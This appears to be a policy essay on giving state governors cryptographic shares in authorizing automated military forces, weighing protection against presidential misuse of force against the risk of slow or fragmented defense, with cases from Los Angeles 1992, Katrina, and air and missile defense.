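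The Texas soldiers who went to Illinois in October 2025 traveled farther than Hamilton's imaginary Virginians and did not turn on anyone, but their orders were to protect federal officers and buildings, which is far milder than the enslavement Hamilton imagined. His argument would lose most of its force if the soldiers were machines, which have no neighbors and do not resent a long journey. His point about officers might still apply in another form, because a command share would again make the use of force depend on someone the president did not choose.

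Hamilton also asked why a tyrant with an obedient army would need the militia. He meant this to reassure people about the militia, but it is a good reason to doubt any safeguard that covers only the Guard.

### States as a check on the president

Jessica Bulman-Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, makes a more modern argument, in which states can check the president without having to win a war. In *Federalism as a safeguard of the separation of powers* (2012), she observed that Congress often relies on states to carry out federal law. When a state disagrees with the president about what a law requires, it can present itself as Congress's faithful agent. The president then has to defend his reading of the statute, and the state can ask Congress or the courts for help.

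Bulman-Pozen noted in *Commandeering, Coercion, and Executive Power* (Just Security, 2026) that the states stopped the Guard deployments by arguing that the president had exceeded his authority under a statute. They did not win on a constitutional rule protecting states from the federal government. Young's *States in the Separation of Powers* (2025) likewise finds that modern federalism law works mainly through checks and balances and gives states few formal protections. Congress could add one by writing governors into the chain of approval.

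A share would also require the president to get approval before acting, whereas a state can sue only once he has acted or is about to. Punishment afterward is a weak deterrent. Finkelstein thinks a president is unlikely to be successfully prosecuted for misusing troops, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents have immunity for official acts.

The president cannot dismiss governors, and they have two other advantages as holders of a share. Most states elect them in midterm years, when the president's party usually loses ground, as it did in November 2026. Governors also work in fifty different capitals. Plotters could surround Congress with one battalion, but detaining 25 governors on the same night would be much harder.

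A governor who refused would probably have public support, at least at first. States United's *Sharing the Facts About Domestic Military Deployment and State Authority* reports that fewer than a quarter of Americans surveyed thought Trump should be able to deploy Guard units without the governor's consent. But States United campaigns on the issue, and people may feel differently about a particular riot than about the general principle.

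### Governors divide by party

Bulman-Pozen's later work makes it harder to see governors as neutral guardians of the law. In *Partisan Federalism* (2014), she argues that states oppose the federal government largely because the other party controls it. In 2010, for example, Republican officials in 27 states sued to overturn President Barack Obama's health care law, and no Democratic state official joined them. She sees nothing inherent in state government that makes it resist a president, though she does not claim that party explains everything states do.

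The 2025 deployments fit her argument closely. The Office of the Governor of California announced that every Democratic governor opposed the June call-up (*All democratic governors stand united against President Trump’s militarization in Los Angeles*, 2025). The Democratic Governors Association's *Statement from Democratic Governors on Donald Trump’s Use of California’s National Guard* lists the 22 who joined Newsom. The Lawrence Times (2025) reported that all but four Democratic governors signed another protest in August, when Trump threatened to send troops to Chicago.

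Republicans mostly supported the president or said nothing. On October 8, 20 Republican attorneys general filed a brief defending his plan to use Oregon and California troops in Portland, while Democratic attorneys general or governors from 24 states filed one against it. Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, said Chicago "could use some help," according to Fox 21's *Bipartisan US governors' group faces division over Trump's deployment of troops*. The National Governors Association took no position, and Newsom and Pritzker threatened to leave it.

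The most prominent Republican to object was the association's chairman, Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma. He said that no state should send its Guard into another over the receiving governor's objection, and that Oklahomans "would lose their mind" if Pritzker had sent troops to their state while Joe Biden was president. But Murphy and Mulvihill (2025) reported in *Oklahoma’s governor opposes sending out-of-state troops to states that don’t welcome them* that Stitt thought Trump should have federalized the Illinois Guard instead, which Pritzker also opposed. Stitt objected more to the soldiers coming from another state than to the president overriding a governor.

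Politicians who no longer faced voters found it easier to oppose their own party. More than two dozen former governors asked to file a brief against the Texas deployment, including Republicans William Weld of Massachusetts and Marc Racicot of Montana. Goodman also reported in the New York Times that Abbott's campaign had emailed supporters to promote the deployment. A sitting governor can gain a lot by helping a president her party's voters like.

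Governors of both parties have sometimes united against the federal government, as they did over the 2006 law on federalizing the Guard and over the Space Force transfer. In 2007 Governor Easley told senators that he had never seen governors "as united on any issue." Both measures threatened every governor's power, but the deployments of 2025 hurt only the states where the troops went. Governors might therefore unite to keep their shares and then divide by party over how to use them.

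Governors' shares may be enough to stop domestic misuse in some cases. A president who wants to misuse force will probably aim it at his opponents, and their governors often belong to the other party. The governors of California, Oregon and Illinois all had a partisan reason to refuse the president in 2025. If each had held a share that he needed, he would have had to do without automated forces in those states.

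A national majority rule would have been less reliable, because Republicans held enough governorships in October 2025 to approve an order even without Stitt. The main gap in a local rule is that it doesn't protect cities whose governors support the president. Memphis and New Orleans had Democratic mayors, but the governors of Tennessee and Louisiana, who would have held the shares, wanted the troops.

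Party loyalty may also weaken when the president asks for something plainly unlawful. After the 2020 election, the Republican governors of Georgia and Arizona certified Biden's victories in their states despite pressure from Trump. But state law gave them a clear duty. A request to put down unrest usually leaves much more room for argument, so a governor who wants to agree can find a reason to do so.

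The parties' quarrel over federal power is also getting worse. *Agonistic Federalism* (Huq and Clopton, 2026) argues that conflict between states and the federal government has recently intensified so much that older theories of how they share power may be obsolete. A scheme that worked when governors were on friendly terms might not work when they accuse one another of invasion.

### Forces outside the Guard

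A president who could not use the Guard's machines might turn to the regular military, as Trump did with the Marines in Los Angeles, or to armed federal agencies. Bulman-Pozen argues that the Trump administration has built "effectively a federal police force" by enlarging Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and assigning other federal agents to immigration patrols.

The Constitution does little to protect states from this. Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, the federal government may not order state officials to carry out its policies. California's police can therefore decline to help with immigration arrests, but the state cannot stop federal agents from making them. Similarly, a governor whose share covered only Guard machines could withhold her state's help but could not keep a federal force out.

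To close this gap, Congress would have to give governors a share in command of every armed federal machine in their states, whichever agency owned it. Otherwise the president could transfer the Army's drones to ICE or have ICE buy its own. He might also argue in court that Congress cannot make orders to the regular Army depend on state officials, and no court has ruled on a law like this.

The broader rule would interfere with ordinary law enforcement. Federal agents work in every state every day, and a governor could use her share to stop them from sending a robot into a building where a kidnapper is holding hostages. Congress could exempt small machines, but then it would also have to limit how many an agency could use at once, since enough small machines would amount to an army.

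The president could still use human soldiers and agents under any of these rules. This is less of a loophole than it seems, because people can refuse unlawful orders.

### Who pays and who owns the equipment

The federal government could also put pressure on states through the Guard itself, which it almost entirely funds and equips. Under 32 U.S.C. 710, military property that it issues to the Guard still belongs to the United States. Easley told senators in 2007 that the military was leaving Guard equipment in Iraq while states ran short of equipment for hurricanes and forest fires.

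Another statute, 32 U.S.C. 108, lets the president cut off federal money to a state's Guard if the state breaks the rules governing the Guard. After *Abbott v. Biden* limited the Pentagon's power to punish Guard members, a retired general told Army Times (2023) that withholding money was the Pentagon's only remaining recourse.

Threatening to withhold federal money from states can be very effective. *Federalist No. 46*, a modern commentary on Madison's essay published on David Kopel's website, argues that the South's formal resistance to school desegregation ended after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 cut off federal education money to segregated schools, and that troops had not ended it. Madison expected states to fight a federal government that threatened their authority, but he did not consider how much they would come to depend on its money.

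Courts do require conditions on federal money to be clear, to relate to the program, and to leave states a real choice. The Supreme Court enforced the last requirement in 2012, when it ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money if the state refused to expand the program. Courts have also stopped the Trump administration from making all transportation money depend on help with immigration enforcement.

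But these rules concern offers with conditions, and an administration can also cancel money outright. In July 2026 a court ruled for 24 states whose school, health and research money the administration had unlawfully canceled. The same month, the Energy Department acknowledged that it had cut hundreds of grants to Democratic states because of their politics. A governor with a share in command would have to expect similar cuts and might wait a year or more for a court to restore the money.

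How much federal control of equipment and supplies matters depends on what a governor's share lets her do. If she can only block orders, she needs little more than a signing device and some advisers, and the president cannot weaken her veto by taking back the Guard's trucks. If she can command machines of her own, she also needs spare parts, ammunition and software updates, all of which the federal government could withhold.

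### Pressure on individual governors

A president can threaten a governor personally as well as her state's budget. On October 8, 2025, Trump said that Governor Pritzker and Chicago's mayor "should be in jail." A federal investigation can leave a governor with years of legal fees and make her lose her next election, even if prosecutors never bring charges.

A share in command gives a governor some protection because the president needs her active approval. If she is in jail, in hiding or too frightened to answer, he still doesn't have it. An indictment would not remove her from office, and if she did have to leave, state law would decide who succeeded her, so the president could not take her place as Papen did in Prussia.

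The local rule would put all the president's pressure on one governor. A national rule would force him to win over many, though if he were one approval short, he could concentrate on the weakest holdout. Governors from his own party may be the easiest to push, since he can legally support a rival in their next primary.

### When a governor misuses force

Governors can misuse troops as well. In March 2021 Abbott began Operation Lone Star, a border mission that Texas runs with Guard members on state active duty. By April 2024 it had cost Texas taxpayers more than $10 billion, according to Kyle Miller of Protect Democracy, who opened the Brookings panel. Fourteen Republican governors had sent Guard members to help. South Dakota's governor, Kristi Noem, paid for her state's contingent partly with a $1 million gift from a private donor in Tennessee.

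Miller said there was little oversight of such missions beyond a state legislature's control of the budget. Craig McKinley, a former head of the National Guard Bureau, told the panel that federal troops, Guard members in several legal statuses and the separate Texas State Guard were all working in the same area at the border. He worried that they would be confused about when they could use force.

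In January 2024, Texas soldiers on the mission took over Shelby Park, on the riverfront in the border city of Eagle Pass, and kept out most of the federal Border Patrol agents who had been working there. The Department of Homeland Security demanded access, and Texas refused. On January 22 the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to let federal agents cut razor wire that Texas had laid along the river. The order did not require Texas to leave the park, and the soldiers stayed and kept laying wire.

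Abbott declared that Texas was facing an invasion and that its constitutional right to defend itself overrode federal statutes. Every other Republican governor except Vermont's signed a statement supporting him. Some Democrats urged Biden to federalize the Texas Guard, as Eisenhower had done with Arkansas's, but Biden did not.

Nobody fired a shot in the park, and the soldiers and agents on both sides had good reasons not to. Armed machines under Abbott's command might have followed an order to keep federal agents out without hesitation. If his share in command had been only a veto, it would not have helped him take the park, because he could not have used it to send anything there.

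### Blocking and commanding

Madison and Hamilton wrote about states that had their own forces. A command share could give a governor something similar if it let her order machines into action on her own. It could also let her only approve or block the president's orders. The objections apply differently to these two versions.

| Problem | If the governor can only block | If she can also command |
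|---|---|---|
| She supports the president | She approves his order | She can also send him machines for use elsewhere |
| He uses other federal forces | She can stop them only if the rule covers them | She can resist them, but might start a fight |
| The federal government cuts off money | Her veto still works | Her machines may stop working |
| The president threatens her | He has to make her approve | He could make her attack |
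| She misuses her power | She can keep help away | She can use force herself |

Giving governors only the power to block is safer in almost every row of the table. Its worst failure would be another Little Rock. The power to command helps mainly when a president ignores the law and uses forces that nobody can block. Brizola's brigade helped in that situation in 1961, but three years later the same force sheltered a governor who had joined a coup.

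Congress could also require the president's approval before a governor used her own armed machines. Under that rule, Governor Abbott could not have sent such machines to Shelby Park without President Biden's agreement. But a governor also could not use them for defense against an unlawful president, so she would have little more than a veto, along with much higher maintenance costs.

### What a share would stop, delay or miss

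The case for a governor's share is strongest when a president tries to use automated forces against an election in a state that his opponents govern. Miller recalled reports that Trump's White House had considered ordering the Guard to seize voting equipment after the 2020 election. If a president gave that order to machines that needed the local governor's share, a Democratic governor in a contested state would almost certainly refuse, and the president would have to find people willing to seize the equipment.

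A president with enough time could get Congress to repeal the governors' share or get technicians to replace the machines' chips, so the share would only delay him. That delay could still be decisive after an election. A president who loses in early November has about eleven weeks until his term ends on January 20, when the military gets a new commander in chief. A few months' delay may not matter much to a president with years left in office.

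Governors' shares would not stop all misuse. A governor allied with the president could approve unlawful patrols in her own state's cities, and a mission to guard a building could turn into crowd control after she had approved it. A governor who can only block orders cannot make the president send help to people being attacked by a mob. The shares also apply only to orders, so they would not protect against someone who broke into the machines.

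The most serious gap is in Washington, which has no governor. Congress counts the electoral votes there, and a president who wanted to stop the count would need to control only a few buildings. To protect them, Congress would have to give the District's share to someone the president could not dismiss, such as its elected mayor, or require approval from governors across the country.

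## Would governors' shares slow or fragment defense?

Some defenses would be dangerously slow if a governor had to approve each use. The Guard already avoids this delay for alert fighters, nuclear bases and probably missile interceptors. Governors agree in advance, and the crews come under the president's command when the mission begins. In riots and disasters, troops need hours to arrive anyway, and poor preparation and unclear rules seem to have caused more delay than getting governors' consent.

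### The case for a single command

Alexander Hamilton wrote in the *Federalist* that directing a war, more than any other task of government, calls for "a single hand." One person can decide faster than several, who each have to be found, briefed and persuaded. A ballistic missile fired from North Korea would reach the United States in roughly half an hour, and the defenders would need part of that time to work out where it was going.

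Secrecy, which worried Justice Story in 1827, would also be harder to keep. Consulting all 50 governors and their advisers could reveal the intelligence behind an order to several hundred people.

An enemy could also attack the governors. Under a local rule, a country that wanted to keep American machines from operating in Alaska would only have to kidnap or blackmail one governor, or jam that governor's communications. A national rule would force it to stop many governors, though one cyberattack might do that. It might not need to attack any of them if enough opposed the war, as New England's governors did in 1812.

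If one person's credentials can direct a whole automated force, an enemy who steals them can use that force or shut it down. Sharing authorization with governors makes the force harder to steal but easier to paralyze, so the right balance depends on which danger is worse for a particular weapon.

Shared authorization doesn't have to be slow. To launch American Minuteman nuclear missiles, crews in two of a squadron's five underground control centers normally have to turn their keys. They can do this quickly because they are on watch and only have to check that the order is genuine. A governor could take longer because she might be asleep when the president contacted her, and she would have to judge whether his order was right.

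A single chain of command can also be slow, as it was on September 11, 2001, when no governor caused the delay. According to the 9/11 Commission, the vice president authorized pilots to shoot down hijacked airliners only after the last one had crashed. Military controllers then did not pass the order to the fighters over Washington and New York. Other fighters, from the District's Air Guard, took off with permission to fire that had come through the Secret Service, outside the military chain.

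### Los Angeles, 1992

People who want governors to keep control of the Guard often cite the Los Angeles riots, because the Guard became much less useful to the police after the president took command. The riots began on April 29, 1992, after a jury acquitted four police officers accused of beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. The riots killed at least 54 people and destroyed more than $800 million in property.

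Governor Pete Wilson called up 2,000 Guard members at about nine that evening. Most reached their armories within seven hours, but the first units did not go onto the streets until 2:35 the next afternoon. Schnaubelt, in *Lessons in Command and Control from the Los Angeles Riots* (1997), blames poor preparation for much of the delay. The Guard had moved its ammunition to a camp about 250 miles away and had never rehearsed bringing it back. The helicopter that fetched it had to be loaded by hand, and then a logistics officer diverted it to pick up face shields and batons.

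At 1 a.m. on May 1, Wilson asked for federal troops. About 1,000 Guard members were equipped and waiting for assignments from the police, but neither Wilson nor the mayor believed the deployment was on track. President George H. W. Bush agreed within hours to send soldiers and Marines, and that evening he announced that he would federalize the Guard. The Guard's operations staff did not realize the Guard had been federalized and kept assigning missions until the next morning.

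Before federalization, the Guard had approved virtually every police request for help, but the new federal headquarters approved about 20 percent. A typical request took six to eight hours to answer, and moving a squad across the street counted as a new mission and needed its own approval. Staff also had to revalidate every existing mission each day, which often took longer than approving a new one.

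According to Schnaubelt, the president's order to restore law and order gave the troops authority to enforce the law, so the many people who blame the Posse Comitatus Act for the drop are mistaken. Major General Marvin Covault, the federal commander, had decided that policing was not part of his task. "It was not the military's mission to solve Los Angeles's crime problem," he said. William Webster, a former FBI director who reviewed the response, criticized Covault's headquarters for putting each request through a "nebulous test" of whether the job was military or law enforcement.

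The 20 percent figure may be unreliable. It comes from a briefing by the California Guard, and Schnaubelt was a Guard officer who had served as a liaison to the Los Angeles police during the riots. The headquarters also counted missions inconsistently. It might record security for four nearby intersections as four missions, but a combination of patrols and guard posts as one.

The need for troops had also fallen. The riots were essentially over when the federal troops arrived, and by the fourth day of the deployment crime was less than half its usual level. The police kept asking for soldiers because the help was free and useful. Covault wanted to send the soldiers home, so some of his refusals were probably reasonable.

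In *The 1992 Los Angeles Riots*, Delk gives a more favorable account of the federal command, though he thought federalization did harm in several ways. He had led the Guard's troops in the city until then, and their morale collapsed when they heard that others were coming to restore an order they had already restored. Morale recovered when Covault put a Guard general in charge of all the Army troops, including a regular brigade, and Delk concluded that the combined force "never worked better."

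Los Angeles is weak evidence against giving governors a share in command, because Wilson had asked for the federal troops and nobody withheld consent. The slowdown happened under a single chain of command whose headquarters insisted on approving small tasks. Under state command, battalion commanders had settled those tasks directly with the local police, reported them upward, and gone ahead unless headquarters objected.

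Schnaubelt's remedy was for headquarters to approve kinds of missions in advance. If headquarters had agreed that soldiers could guard shopping malls, the police and the local commander could have chosen which ones. The Guard already worked this way in operations against drug trafficking, for which the defense secretary had approved six categories of missions with 19 subtasks. A governor could use her share similarly, by approving a mission with clear limits. The machines would not need her approval again for each movement within those limits.

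A single commander also cannot make different forces understand each other. When someone fired a shotgun at police officers through the door of a house, one officer shouted "cover me" to the Marines with them. He wanted the Marines to aim their weapons and be ready to fire. They had learned that the words meant to shoot, and they fired more than 200 bullets into the house. Children were home, but nobody inside was hurt.

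The military changed its approach within months. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida that August, the state's Guard stayed under the governor and helped the police, while federal troops concentrated on supplies. Schnaubelt judged this more effective than federalizing the Guard would have been.

### Katrina and the commander with two bosses

Separate commands worked less well after Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005. About 50,000 Guard members served under governors, and about 20,000 regular troops served under Lieutenant General Russel Honoré. Late on September 2, the White House sent Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, a proposal to put Honoré in charge of both forces in her state. He would have answered to her for the Guard and to the president for the regular troops. Blanco declined the proposal the next day.

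A House committee later found that poor integration of the two forces had hampered the response. Blanco's refusal meant that two headquarters had to coordinate their work in the same flooded city, but it did not keep federal troops out of Louisiana. President George W. Bush could have tried to take control of her Guard under the Insurrection Act, but that might have revived the arguments over policing that had slowed the troops in Los Angeles.

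The arrangement Blanco turned down resembles what is now called a dual-status commander, one officer who commands state and federal troops through two separate chains. Under 32 U.S.C. 325, an officer commanding a Guard unit can keep the state command while on federal duty if the president authorizes it and the governor consents. The president and governor can also agree in advance on who would take over the command.

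The president and the governor use the same commander but keep separate chains of command, and neither can give orders to the other's troops. The commander might send Guard members to help police at a checkpoint and regular soldiers to deliver water, because the Posse Comitatus Act restricts only the soldiers. Both leaders have to accept the commander, but neither has to approve the other's orders, so they do not share command. Dual status does show that a president and a governor can quickly agree on a shared arrangement when they want the same thing.

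Governors' shares in command could have slowed or fragmented preparations before Hurricane Sandy reached the East Coast in October 2012. *Sandy Response Reaffirms Value of Dual-status Commanders*, published by the Pentagon's media service, DVIDS, reports that Defense Secretary Leon Panetta appointed dual-status commanders for New Jersey, New Hampshire, New York, Maryland and Rhode Island at governors' request. The commanders in New York and New Jersey went on to lead joint task forces.

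General Charles Jacoby, who headed U.S. Northern Command, the military headquarters for defending North America, said Hurricane Sandy had validated the arrangement. Craig Fugate, who ran the Federal Emergency Management Agency, said it brought in "a lot of resources" more quickly, according to DVIDS's *Northcom, FEMA Build on Hurricane Sandy Response Lessons*.

Northern Command was harsher in private. A month after the storm, its officials wrote a two-page analysis that MuckRock's *Report criticizes military's decision to abandon National Response Framework* calls "exceedingly blunt." They blamed confusion and inefficiency on the military's decision to look for missions outside the federal disaster system. The problem was that troops did not wait for requests, which a single commander does not necessarily prevent.

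Sandy was also an easy political test. Forecasters saw the storm coming, the governors wanted help, and nobody suspected the president of using it as a pretext for a military takeover. In June 2025, President Trump and Governor Newsom could hardly have agreed on a commander for Los Angeles. Dual-status command makes it easier for willing leaders to cooperate, but it doesn't settle what happens when one of them refuses.

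### Crews who change commanders in an instant

Air defense leaves no time for a president and a governor to negotiate. Guard crews have helped with it for decades and have used two methods to reconcile state command with federal control.

During the Cold War, Guard members operated missile batteries around American cities. *Militia Missilemen*, an Army history (Osato, 1968), counts 112 units armed with Nike Hercules missiles in 1967, of which the Guard ran 48. The Guard's units were ready to fire at any hour. They stayed under their governors' command, but a federal air defense commander had operational control, which means he directed how they would fight.

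The Guard batteries' performance does not suggest that state command made them less capable. They scored clearly better than regular Army batteries in annual inspections, though *Militia Missilemen* warns that the inspections were not fully comparable. The Nike Hercules could carry a nuclear warhead, so the country once trusted this divided arrangement with some of its most dangerous weapons.

Today's crews switch legal status when their federal mission begins.

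| Guard crew | When the president's command begins |
|---|---|
| Fighter pilots on alert | At takeoff |
| Air defense controllers in Alaska | When a federal commander declares an air emergency |
| Bomber and nuclear security units | When a federal commander declares a listed event, or at the start of a shift with certain nuclear duties |
| Missile interceptor crews | When they enter the control center to start work |

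According to *A National Solution* (McKinney, 2013), eighteen Air Guard units at the time kept fighters ready to intercept suspicious aircraft. Their pilots prepared on the ground under their governors and entered federal service automatically when they took off.

Alaska's air defense controllers can switch quickly from state to federal command because they and the governor have consented in advance. Under Eleventh Air Force's *Personnel Status Within the 176th Air Defense Squadron (ANG)* (2022), the governor has signed a written agreement, and each squadron member must consent in writing as a condition of the job. When a federal commander declares an "air sovereignty event," everyone working on it enters federal Title 10 status at once, wherever they are. They return to the governor's command when the event ends or when they go off shift.

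The switch relies on section 12301(d), which requires the governor's consent. Alaska's governor has given standing consent, a single approval for a defined mission before it begins, so nobody has to call the governor's office while an unidentified bomber approaches.

Nuclear bases use the same method. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Activation Command Relationships and Personnel Status Within AFGSC for ANG Personnel* (2026) applies to Guard units that work with the Air Force's bombers and land-based nuclear missiles. Each state's governor has signed an agreement. Guard members move into federal service for events that include a nuclear accident and any security response likely to require force. Federal commanders want "a clear and unbroken chain of command" down to each person doing these jobs.

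### The missile interceptors

The existing system closest to an automated force is the one that would try to stop a long-range missile attack on the United States. Colorado's 100th Missile Defense Brigade and Alaska's 49th Missile Defense Battalion operate it, mostly with Guard members. Sensors and software do much of the tracking as a warhead travels through space. The crew assigns interceptors to the warhead and, if necessary, launches them from silos in Alaska or California.

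Brigadier General Ronald Buckley of Northern Command explained in White's *NORTHCOM leader talks partnerships at Missile Defense Symposium* (2016) that the crews are in Title 32 status from day to day and switch to Title 10 status when they "step through the door" to go to work. If this switch uses section 12301(d), as the one in Alaska's air defense squadron does, their governors must also have consented in advance. In October 2023 the Pentagon assigned both units to U.S. Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for the mission.

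The governor therefore has no part in deciding whether to launch. A cryptographic version could work the same way. The governor of Alaska would sign a one-year approval that covered only the use of the interceptors at Fort Greely against missiles in flight. The system would store the approval, and an order from the president or his commander would then be enough to launch.

Such an approval would need careful rules about when it ends, because an enemy could wait to attack until it expired during a crisis. The law could require governors to renew several months early, or keep an approval valid for 90 days after a governor withdrew it. Governors would lose the power to stop the interceptors suddenly, but they have little reason to want it.

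A governor's share in command of missile interceptors might not be worth having. The interceptors are built to destroy a warhead by colliding with it in space and would be useless against a crowd or a legislature, so requiring a governor's approval would do almost nothing to prevent domestic misuse. A mistake in the approval system, however, could let a warhead destroy a city.

Fighters are different because their pilots might have to shoot down an airliner full of Americans, and because the same aircraft can attack people on the ground. Standing consent for automated fighters should therefore cover only targets in the air, and the law should still specify who may order an attack on a civilian aircraft.

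### Who decides that the emergency has begun?

The scope of a governor's standing consent depends on how the event that activates it is defined. In Alaska, Eleventh Air Force defines an air sovereignty event mainly by air defense decisions, such as sending fighters to meet an intruder. But its commander or one of three other officers may also declare one for atypical surveillance or "counter-drug missions." A governor who thought she was agreeing only to help stop Russian bombers might also have agreed to help with missions much closer to police work.

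Global Strike Command similarly lets its commanders declare an event that is not on the list, as long as they specify which Guard members it activates. Units must send the names of activated members to several Air Force offices by the end of the following month. The instruction does not require anyone to tell the governor, although her agreement with the Air Force may require it.

These gaps matter little for guarding bombers, and the people who run the bases need some discretion. The gaps would matter more if standing consent covered armed machines that could operate in a city, because the president could order a subordinate to declare the event. The governor's approval would then have the same weakness as a law that lets the president suspend it by declaring an emergency.

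The existing rules also limit automatic activation. At nuclear bases, it normally covers duties on the base, and commanders are supposed to plan any movement across state lines separately. Part-time members leave federal service by midnight on the day the event ends. Machines could have stricter versions of both limits. They could notify the governor as soon as someone used her standing consent and stop after a day unless she approved more time.

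Many of the reasons for moving Guard members into federal service would not apply to machines. Title 10 status puts an airman under federal military justice and gives him federal legal protection if he shoots an intruder, but a machine needs neither. Its designers would only have to decide whose authorization it accepts, so it would be easier to leave part of that authorization with a governor.

### The counter-drone gap

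The division between state and federal status has left some Guard members with too little authority to counter small drones. *Closing the Title 32 Gap in Domestic Counter-UAS Authority* (Rohlfing, 2026) gives the example of a West Virginia base where Guard members protect C-17 transport aircraft. They would be the first to respond if an unknown drone flew over the runway, but no statute authorizes those in Title 32 status to track it or bring it down.

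Under 10 U.S.C. 130i, the defense secretary may authorize members of the "armed forces" to stop drones that threaten certain military sites, but that term includes Guard members only when they are in federal service. A Guard member who jams or shoots down a drone while working for the governor risks breaking federal law, even though the same person could do it legally once in federal service.

Congress had not closed this gap by June 2026. The Guard's position looks odd because the Safer Skies Act, part of the defense law for fiscal year 2026, had given state and local police new powers against drones. General Nordhaus told senators in April 2026 that Guard members in Title 32 status lack the protections they would have in Title 10 status.

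Rohlfing, a Navy officer, wants Congress to let governors authorize their Guard members to stop drones, at sites and under limits that meet federal standards. Sharing authority this way would speed up defense because Guard members already beside the runway could act. A commander can also try to switch them to federal status, but Rohlfing thinks it makes little sense to change their legal status before they can deal with a drone overhead.

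The power would need limits because equipment that disables a hostile drone can also disable one that a journalist is using to film soldiers at a protest. Restricting the power to threats against listed sites, as federal law does now, would prevent most such misuse without requiring anyone to call the governor.

### Cyberattacks

Governors and the Guard's supporters both complain of delay in cyber defense, but they blame different parts of the system. *Governors Push Back*, a Military.com article on a National Governors Association survey, reports governors' concern that federal control of deployment decisions could slow a state's response when ransomware, software that locks data until the owner pays, hits local governments.

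There is little evidence for this complaint so far. The article relies mostly on unnamed officials and describes no attack in which federal control delayed the Guard. The concern is still plausible, because a state cannot use its cyber specialists to restore a county's emergency phone system while they are busy with a federal mission.

NGAUS, by contrast, says that Title 32 status keeps the Guard's cyber troops from getting the equipment, training and federal missions they need. It wants a quick, predictable way to move them into Title 10 status while preserving governors' authority. McKinney proposed a similar system in 2013, in which Guard cyber specialists would be on alert like fighter pilots. They would normally work for their governors and switch automatically to federal status if an attack required a federal response.

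An advance agreement could address both complaints. The governor could let specialists join a federal response as soon as an attack met certain conditions, and the federal government could promise to leave enough of them for the state. The governor could also give standing consent for automated cyber defenses to block attacks on listed networks. That consent should not cover searching residents' computers or shutting down a news site, since a president could use those powers against his opponents.

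### Which missions could wait for a governor?

The time available matters, and so does the harm a president could do with the same machines at home. A governor's approval is most useful when a mission is dangerous to residents and leaves time to consult the governor.

| Mission | Time to decide | Governor's part |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting abroad | Varies | None |
| Stopping ballistic missiles | Minutes | None, or standing consent |
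| Intercepting aircraft over the US | Minutes | Standing consent, only for targets in the air |
| Stopping drones at military sites | Seconds or minutes | Standing consent for listed sites |
| Blocking cyberattacks | Seconds to hours | Standing consent for listed networks |
| Repelling foreign troops on US soil | Minutes to hours | Standing consent that soon expires unless renewed |
| Unarmed disaster relief | Hours | Standing consent |
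| Controlling riots, policing, or guarding elections | Hours to days | A new approval for each mission |

Repelling an invasion is the hardest of these to define. Machines should not have to wait for a governor while foreign soldiers come ashore. But Governor Abbott called migration an invasion in 2024, so the law would have to limit standing consent to attacks by another country's armed forces. It could also require Congress or a group of governors to confirm such an attack within a few days, as long as the machines could keep fighting if the attack made a vote impossible.

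In a riot, the delay from asking a governor for her share looks small compared with the time it has taken to move troops. In 1992 the California Guard needed about 17 hours to put its first soldiers on the street, and the regular Army's task force needed about 25 to finish arriving. Automated forces stored nearby might arrive in ten minutes, which would make the governor's answer the slowest step. Even if she took two hours, they would arrive much sooner than the soldiers did in 1992. People can still die in two hours, but police and human troops could respond without her share while she decides.

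Shares could also fragment an operation that crossed state lines. If five governors each set different limits on force, the machines would have to behave differently in each state, and an enemy or a rioter could learn where the rules were weakest. The states could reduce this problem by agreeing on standard missions in advance, much as California's Guard and police did a week after the riots. Their list allowed patrols and traffic control, for example, but excluded hostage negotiations and searches for evidence. Governors would then approve or refuse a standard mission instead of writing their own.

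Standing consent is safest for machines that can do only one job. An interceptor in a silo cannot be used to patrol a city, but an armed drone that guards a runway could also be flown over a protest. A governor's advance approval for guarding the runway would protect residents only if the drone could reliably distinguish the two tasks. Since location checks can be fooled, Congress might do better to buy separate machines for air defense, without the weapons and software needed to police a street.
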